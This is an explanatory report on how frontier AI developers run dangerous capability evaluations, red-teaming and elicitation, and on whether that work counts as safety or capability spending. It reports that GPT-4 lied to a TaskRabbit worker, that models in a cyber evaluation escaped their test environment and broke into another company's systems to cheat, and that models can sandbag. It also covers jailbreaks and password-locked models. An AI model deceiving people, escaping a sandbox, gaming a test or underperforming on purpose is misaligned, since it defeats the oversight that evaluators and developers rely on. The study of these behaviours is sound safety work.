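# Dangerous capability evaluations and red-teaming: safety work or capability elicitation?

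## What evaluation and red-teaming teams do, and why the classification matters

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a model, and sometimes while they are still training it, they pay staff, academics, independent experts and specialist firms to find out what harm it could do. These evaluators write tests, attack the model with hostile prompts, and report what they find to the managers who decide on release.

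The companies describe this as safety work, and much of it plainly is. But to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, a tester has to get it to do that thing, or something close to it. That can take a lot of effort, and the resulting prompts, tools and data have other uses. Whether the cost should count as safety spending is therefore less obvious than it looks, and this starts to matter once people set targets for how much developers should spend on safety.

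### The vocabulary

A *dangerous capability evaluation* is a structured test of whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as aiding a cyberattack. The test itself can be harmless. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to steer a conversation until an unsuspecting human partner says a particular word. A model that often wins has a skill that would be useful to a fraudster.

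In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that definition, whether an impressive skill is dangerous depends on who is using the model and what else stands in their way. Musheno cites two studies of how much AI helps novices in biology, which point to different conclusions. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a 153-person laboratory trial, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-step work.

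*Red-teaming* means acting as an adversary to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can record the failures and fix them. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how testers found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An evaluation starts from a fixed question, while a red-teamer looks for new ones. The two overlap in practice because OpenAI turns some of its red-teamers' findings into automated evaluations.

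*Elicitation* is the effort spent on getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason in steps could raise its performance significantly. Any test run before that discovery would have understated what the model could do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better-funded user could draw out.

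A *mitigation* is a change that lowers risk, such as a trained refusal, a filter, tighter security or a delayed release. For the voice problem, one mitigation would be a filter that blocks output in any voice outside an approved set.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability, to the safeguards it promises to apply when a model reaches them. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The company then requires stronger security controls.

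### Capabilities, safeguards and decisions

It helps to separate three questions: what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and what the developer does about the answers. A model can do well on one and badly on another.

GPT-4 illustrates the difference between a model's capabilities and its safeguards. OpenAI analysed two versions for the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards) in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One was an early version trained to do little more than follow instructions, and the other was close to the launch product, with further training to make it helpful and harmless. When OpenAI discussed risks, it often described the early version because its behaviour reflected the risks with minimal mitigations. A refusal from the launch version is some evidence that the safeguard works, but no evidence about whether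 the underlying model has the knowledge.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, makes the same distinction. It covers only whether models have dangerous abilities and leaves methods for testing new safeguards to other documents. It also advises testers to distinguish a model's limitations from its refusals.

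The questions a red team can answer depend on which version of a model it gets, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. Testing a model without mitigations shows the developer its base level of risk, but such a model is harder to use and unlike anything customers will see. Testing the finished product allows a proper attack on every safeguard, but the findings arrive after the public has the model. Capability testing can also involve more than passive observation. OpenAI left the raw GPT-4 model, which it had trained only to predict text, out of its comparison because the outside experts had trouble using it to bring out the behaviour they were looking for, so some of the training that made GPT-4 a better product also made it easier to test.

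Yet another group decides what to do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Safeguards Reports, which cover the design and effectiveness of the protections. An internal group of safety leaders reviews both and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

A measurement lowers risk only if it changes what somebody does. Shevlane and colleagues list delaying or pausing a training run, training a smaller model instead, adjusting the deployment plan, and advising against release altogether as possible responses. A clean result may also be useful if it rightly reassures people, though Shevlane and colleagues warn that too much faith in evaluations could create a false sense of security and lead to the release of risky models.

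### From outside testers to published frameworks

OpenAI first used outside red-teamers on a major release in 2022, for its image generator DALL-E 2. For a more ambitious exercise on GPT-4, it began recruiting outside experts that August, eventually more than 50, in fields from nuclear risk to education. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the group leaned towards people with higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also notes that "red teaming" had become a loose label for several kinds of testing, so a company's account of how much red-teaming it does may cover different kinds of work.

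OpenAI contracted outside cybersecurity specialists, who found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but did poorly at building working attacks. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became the independent evaluator METR. ARC tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to new servers without human help. It put GPT-4 inside a *scaffold*, a simple program around the model that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. In one much-repeated episode, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it falsely claimed to have poor eyesight.

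ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. However, it could not train the model further for the task, and it never had the final version, which had a longer context and better problem-solving. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement of the launched model would require testing the final version and training it for the task. This left an elicitation gap of unknown size in the first well-known dangerous capability evaluation.

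In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities set out a framework for evaluating models for extreme risks. They separated evaluations of dangerous capabilities from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that its training had gone wrong. They recommended that developers use the results in decisions about training, deployment and security, and in reports to outsiders.

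Google DeepMind ran a programme of this sort the following year. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues tested the company's Gemini models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

Meanwhile, developers had begun to write down how they would respond to such results. The first safety framework appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, and nine set capability thresholds. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. This gap matters because less thorough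 testing can miss that a model has crossed a threshold.

Opinions differ on how much these documents bind anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, gives companies credit for fuller frameworks but describes them as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, which scores the twelve against 65 criteria, notes that new laws incorporate the frameworks into reporting requirements. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Some evaluation work is therefore now needed to comply with the law, which raises the question of whether a company should get credit for it as a safety investment.

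### Why the label matters

The best-known spending target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024. They want big technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on the R&D challenges described in the paper and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use".

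"The above R&D challenges" refers to a list that includes "Evaluation for dangerous capabilities" alongside interpretability, robustness and others, so some evaluation work was meant to count. Under that heading, the paper calls for research into "rigorous methods to elicit and assess AI capabilities" and ways to predict those capabilities before training. Running an established test on one more model is not that kind of research, so it would have to qualify under the broader phrase about ensuring safety, which could cover a great deal. When the first version came out in October 2023, TIME described the target as money for projects that "promote safe and ethical use of AI", which drops the link to the list.

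The paper also describes a third of the budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". This is odd if taken literally, because a company that spent one-third on safety and the rest on capabilities would be spending twice as much on capabilities. The two sums would be equal only if another third went to something counted as neither, a category the paper does not define. Work that serves both purposes is an obvious candidate.

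Other targets would treat the same work differently. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Testing whether a model can help a novice hacker is not alignment research in any ordinary sense, so it would fall outside that pledge. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that government require a minimum percentage of compute for safety research, which it describes as studying and managing the risks of the systems companies are building. Evaluation easily fits that description. But a compute target would barely count the work of a human red-teamer, which costs mostly wages, while an automated evaluation with thousands of long attempts could fill a noticeable part of the quota.

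These choices can greatly change the *safety share* (safety spending divided by a stated total) because the starting figures are low. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Including or excluding a few percentage points of evaluation work would change a share of that size considerably.

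Two problems make the counting hard, and the first is that the work has mixed effects. Shevlane and colleagues warned about this at the outset. A published result can show hostile governments or criminals what is possible. Other people can train their own models on a test dataset, and an elicitation technique that works on one model may bring out the same ability in similar ones. The developer can also learn from all of this. For example, a test of whether a model can stand in for a research engineer measures an ability the company wants to sell and use. Bengio and colleagues point out that better tests would also allow smaller safety margins, so a developer could reasonably release a model it would otherwise have held back out of caution.

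Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be hazardous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the incident as a case of both dangerous capability and loss of control. OpenAI presumably learned something about safety from the evaluation, but it would be strange to count its whole cost as a contribution to safety.

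Gan's work suggests that whether safety research also advances capability matters for policy as well as for classification. In his simulations, a regulator who fixes a constant share of compute for safety before knowing how safety research works loses little by committing early, provided the safety work does not also advance capability. If it does, both the loss and the range of feasible allocations change. He adds that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder than detecting the compute.

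The other problem is that people outside the company do much of the work, and the developer does not always pay them. Ahmad and colleagues list individual experts, academic groups, specialist red-teaming organisations and public contests with bounties. Some work also goes to *human-data vendors*, which supply people to write, rate or attack model outputs, and one contract may cover both hostile testing and ordinary training data. If a developer hires a specialist firm, an industry-wide total of "safety spending" could count the payment twice, once as the developer's expense and once as the firm's revenue. If a university researcher does the same testing on a public grant, the developer's accounts may not show any spending on it.

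## How a dangerous capability evaluation is run, and why it requires elicitation

The steps are much the same regardless of who does the testing or pays for it. Evaluators decide which harm worries them, choose tasks that stand in for it, pick a version of the model, try to get its best performance (elicitation), compare the result with what people can do, and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The elicitation step is what makes the work hard to classify.

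An evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates these steps. It tests whether a model can attack a company's network from start to finish without human help.

### Choosing the threat and the tasks

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what currently stops them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually build it with specialists in the field, using past incidents and forecasts of the model's future capabilities. They need to specify the attacker because, as CSIS points out, a state programme may already have materials and equipment that a novice lacks.

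The choice of tasks depends on how close the model might be to a dangerous level. The quickest check is to compare its scores on standard benchmarks with those of an older model that the developer has judged safe to release. If the new model scores lower on all of them, it may need no further testing. Some of these benchmarks measure skills that developers sell. For example, the Forum lists SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, as a way to assess autonomous abilities.

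If the benchmark results are inconclusive, evaluators can test the model on a bottleneck, a skill that specialists think most would-be attackers lack. They can also simulate a large part of the attack. AISI does this with cyber ranges, which are mock networks built for practice attacks. Its corporate range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI counts the steps a model completes to measure partial progress. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

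### Choosing the version of the model

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so some developers keep "low-refusal" versions purely for testing. The Forum notes that developers may give these versions extra training in the skill they are worried about. The reasoning is that even attackers with few resources can often get around refusals, through jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) or a little further training.

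Anthropic's 2026 results show how much the version matters. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, its Mythos 5 model scored far higher than an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model, Fable 5, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cyber requests and make it fall back to that older model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. A model may look safe only because it is not very capable, and its results then don't show whether the same safeguards would work on a stronger successor.

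Evaluators must also decide when to test. Some developers experiment with testing snapshots of a model during training, then using automated measures to check that the final version has not changed too much. The Forum does not consider these methods reliable yet.

### Getting the best performance

METR (2024) published an unusually detailed example procedure for elicitation. The evaluators first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. They then run it on practice tasks, read the transcripts and sort the failures by cause.

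Some failures are "spurious", such as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits its answer without checking it. Evaluators should fix these problems wherever they appear, or count the run as a success. Other failures look "real", such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to fix these too, with more training or a better scaffold, but only on the practice tasks. Failures between these two types involve trade-offs, because a fix that helps with one kind of task could hurt on another.

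The evaluators repeat this until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep turning up. They then run the real test on tasks they have kept separate, so that they do not tune the scaffold to the answers. METR described the procedure as "reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that way.

Elicitation has no natural stopping point. In principle, the effort should match what the attacker in the threat model could manage. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A test simulating a lone novice might therefore use common jailbreaks and public tools, while one simulating a state needs something closer to a research programme.

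### Comparing the model with people

A score is hard to interpret without a reference point, such as a human baseline, in which experts attempt the same tasks under timed conditions. Human baselines are difficult to collect for long tasks. AISI bases its estimates for the longest cyber tasks on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and has few human baselines for them.

The other option is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform with a model than without it. In an early example, OpenAI recruited 100 participants, half of them biology experts with PhDs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious trial, the 153-person laboratory study that CSIS cites, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models with their safety classifiers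 turned off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that mimic the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. The researchers later pooled the data across tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

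An uplift trial also has an elicitation gap, because it measures the participants' skill with the model as well as the model's abilities. METR (2026), whose staff helped run the trial, notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar gap in tests done entirely on a computer. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, yet models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

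### Judging the result and reporting it

Experts' performance can serve as a threshold. If novices with a model still do much worse than a specialist on the key tasks, the developer has some reason to think that lack of expertise still limits them. This worked better when models were weaker. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so a high score no longer distinguished a dangerous model from one that was only good at tests.

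The final assessment is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence. Anthropic used expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests to assess the biological risk of its Mythos Preview model. It still placed the later Mythos 5 below its higher biological threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

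METR's procedure ends with a report that explains the failures and lists anything suspicious, such as very different scores on repeated runs. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. An outside evaluator may struggle to declare this without the developer's help. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities.

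### Why a score is only a lower bound

If a model completes a task without cheating or having memorised the answer, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. A score therefore gives a lower bound on the model's ability but little information about the upper bound.

Repeated attempts show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

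1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In fifty attempts it is about 92%. An evaluator who reports a 5% success rate and an attacker who succeeds on the thirtieth try may therefore be using the same model.

By the same formula, a run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all of ten attempts about 60% of the time, and even one with a 26% success rate would do so about 5% of the time. In May 2026 a new version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who stopped after three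 attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures.

Real attempts are not fully independent, however, and an average can hide this. A model could score 5% on a set of twenty tasks by always solving one and never solving the others. Ten attempts at each task would still give 5%, while applying the formula to the average would give 40%. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that spreading a fixed budget over several separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model had to work for a long time in one environment, as an intruder in a network would.

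The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a successful attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. This raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. Hackers usually know when they have got in, but novices with a laboratory protocol may not know whether it is any good. Outside a test, a defender who notices the first few failed attempts may block the rest.

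### The methods and what they add

Besides repeated attempts, evaluators have three main ways to draw out more ability. *Prompting* means changing the instructions, for instance by asking the model to plan first or including a few solved examples. This takes mostly staff time. Engineers have to build a *scaffold*, and running it takes more computing power. *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on a modest amount of data. It requires access to the model's internals or a training service, and often good demonstrations, which evaluators may have to pay experts to produce.

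*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares these methods using published results rather than new experiments. It converts the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with an improved prompt performs as well as a model without it that was trained with five times as much computing power, the prompt has a gain of 5. Most of the techniques reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

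| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| A scaffold that delegates subtasks to copies of the model | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a trained checker choose | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
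| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator | More than 20 on facts, maths and questions about time | About 0.1% | 1 |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model.

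Many of the techniques help only with certain tasks, so a gain of 20 on a maths benchmark does not make a model as useful overall as one with twenty times the training. The figures also leave out labour, which matters a great deal for evaluation budgets. Even so, the review gave good reason to doubt any safety test that used a model exactly as it came out of training.

### Recovering hidden abilities

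Evaluators rarely know what a model could do under ideal conditions, so it is hard to tell whether their elicitation has worked. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by deliberately hiding a model's abilities. They trained the model to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning the model without the password, and compared the result with its performance when given the password to see how much they had missed.

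On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Training on one type of problem could also restore performance on other types, including abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

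When many of the demonstrations were wrong, however, performance stayed below the model's real level no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of showing the model examples, could recover most of the ability, but only if the model's starting answers were good enough. This is a problem for testing models that are better than people at a task, because nobody can write good demonstrations for them.

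A password-locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons, which is known as sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to detect models that another team had trained to underperform. That study also got good results from training, but the same caveat applies. Neither password-locked models nor fine-tuning can show how much a model would gain from a better scaffold, which Greenblatt and colleagues did not study.

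### How large the gap is

An early experiment by METR (2024) compared the gains from a developer's ordinary training with those from deliberate elicitation. On 195 tasks in areas such as coding, research and system administration, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time with a simple scaffold. A version that OpenAI had trained further for its customers reached 30%. METR then added better tools and a system that proposed eight actions at each step and chose the best, using a model trained on 8,947 human ratings. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that a model already trained competently for this kind of work is hard to improve dramatically.

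More recent results from AISI point the other way, at least for hacking. Evaluators usually cap the computing power a model can use on a task by limiting its tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests of frontier models with the cybersecurity firm Irregular, in which the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

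AISI also expresses the gap as a time horizon, defined here as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. On the cyber ranges, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill.

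Hacking may be unusually well suited to this approach, since a model can test an exploit, see that it failed and try something else. McFadyen and colleagues compared the token limits typical of published tests with much larger ones, and the gains varied widely by benchmark. The average gain was about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, though the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and differs a lot between models. The gain was about 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

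The gain from raising the token limit also depends on the starting limit. AISI reports that software scores rose by about 25% when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the gain on SWE-Bench Pro was tiny. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro already allow up to about 16 million tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues started from a limit that already captured most of the benefit.

Results on scaffolds are also mixed. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. By contrast, in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for a small one, GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat a much larger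 unscaffolded model on all four benchmarks. The improvement was greatest where the scaffold could turn part of the reasoning into fixed steps.

The gap is therefore small for some tasks and very large for others, and it can grow after the test. Outsiders keep finding better methods, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a developer probably cannot imitate the efforts of the whole machine-learning research community. The price of running a model at a given level of performance also falls by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Performance that only a government could afford during testing may be affordable for a small criminal group a year or two later. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protections that begin well below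 the dangerous level of ability.

### What an evaluation costs

A single automated run is cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average hacking attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 to nearly $100. The total rises because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 for one model, before anyone tried a different prompt or scaffold.

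Larger comparisons cost more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, reports that one academic leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. In another project, the cost of the same tasks varied by a factor of 33 depending on the agent's setup. A low cost may therefore mean that the scaffold was efficient or that the test ended too soon.

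Staff time is harder to price. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and spent less effort on the rest. Building the tasks is a separate expense. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of expert troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, cost $2.9 million.

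The 153-person laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Evaluators can reuse a benchmark, which seems to make it better value, but much of that advantage disappears if models outperform experts within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing a second model at the same time adds little to the total. METR considers the shortage of people who can organise such trials a bigger obstacle than money.

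Participants can also be hard to find. In a separate study of how much AI speeds up software developers, METR (2026) cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. More developers also declined because they did not want to work without AI. Measuring uplift requires a proper comparison group, so an evaluator may have to pay more to find people willing to work without the model.

The most informative tests are also too slow for release schedules. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned launch, and four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes evaluators struggling with both this pace and rising computing costs. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, to check whether the quicker tests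 are still reliable.

### When testing starts to look like development

A team following METR's elicitation procedure trains a model to use tools, builds software around it, reads its failures, fixes the common ones and measures the improvement on fresh tasks. A team building a commercial agent does much the same. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to work closely with post-training teams, which turn raw models into products, because those teams know how to get good performance. AISI wants elicitation practices shared across the safety, security and "broader capabilities communities".

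Experiments also show that evaluation work and capability work overlap. In METR's 2024 study, OpenAI's work on its product improved GPT-4's performance the most, and METR's deliberate elicitation added less. Two years later, the scaffolds that METR, a nonprofit, had built to measure autonomous ability performed about as well as two commercial coding agents, at least on METR's own tasks.

Evaluation work still differs from product development, and a developer that wanted a better product would spend its money somewhat differently. An evaluator can fix a bug by hand and count the run as a success, but that success would be no use to a customer. One successful break-in in fifty attempts could be a serious finding, though the same success rate would make a product worthless. Evaluators also have little reason to make a model pleasant, fast or cheap to run.

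It is hard to separate drawing out an ability from creating one. Greenblatt and colleagues consider a model to have an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate as a professional would, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. This distinction is harder to draw with fine-tuning. In their own experiment, the researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it. But when someone fine-tunes an ordinary model and it gets better at a dangerous task, the fine-tuning may have uncovered an old skill or taught the model a new one.

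The answer may hardly matter for a safety test, since an attacker could do the same training, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether the developer has paid for safety work or capability work. A company could keep its evaluations clearly separate from capability work by using simple prompts, small budgets and no further training, but the resulting low scores would be much weaker evidence that its model was safe.

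## What evaluation work leaves behind for capability development

Besides a score, a thorough evaluation leaves the developer with the tasks, the grading software, the scaffold and a record of where the model went wrong. A team trying to make the model more capable could use all of these.

### How a test becomes a training tool

The tasks and the grader matter most, because together they are close to a training environment. Reinforcement learning and automated evaluation both need realistic tasks, a safe place to run them, and a grader that can score thousands of attempts without human help. Evaluators use the scores to describe the model, but a training team would use them to reward the best attempts and so change the model's behavior.

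Evaluation tasks can also guide development even if nobody trains on them, because engineers try different data and training methods and keep whichever raise the score. Some evaluations are too slow for either training or guiding development. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, took months to produce one result. But a computer can mark many hacking challenges instantly by checking whether the model found a hidden piece of text.

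Scaffolds are more obviously reusable. Barnes's *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* describes ARC's scaffold for its self-replication tests as a small amount of code, and commercial coding agents work on the same principle. Improvements to the surrounding software also reach other users. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety found faults in a shared framework called Harbor while testing models on a coding benchmark, and contributed fixes that benefit everyone who uses Harbor, whatever their purpose.

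A record of a model's failures gives developers a list of things to work on. If evaluators notice that a model often submits answers without checking them, a training team can add practice tasks that reward checking. METR's elicitation procedure routinely produces such a record.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a safety evaluation being reused for capability development is a coding benchmark. Academic researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from a real problem that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and the report and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else.

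OpenAI became involved because of its Preparedness Framework, which then had a risk category called "Model Autonomy". The ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the category's "Medium" level. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some SWE-bench tasks were hard or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to skill, so the benchmark understated what models could do. The *SWE-bench* project's news page describes the August 2024 release as the second part of a collaboration with OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks severe risks. In the first part, that June, the team supported a move to standardised software containers for running the tests.

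For the new version, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them, mostly because the tests might reject a correct answer or the problem report was too vague. It published 500 of the rest, along with the reviewers' notes and better software for running the benchmark. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

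This was reasonable safety work, since a test that understates models' abilities could lead OpenAI to miss a risk. But coding is also one of the main things AI developers sell, and the repairs made the benchmark a better measure of it. By February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark had become "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases", and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

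OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that month for two reasons. First, many tasks were still faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's hidden tests required a function name that the problem report never mentioned. Second, the benchmark was contaminated, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the fix, including the line numbers.

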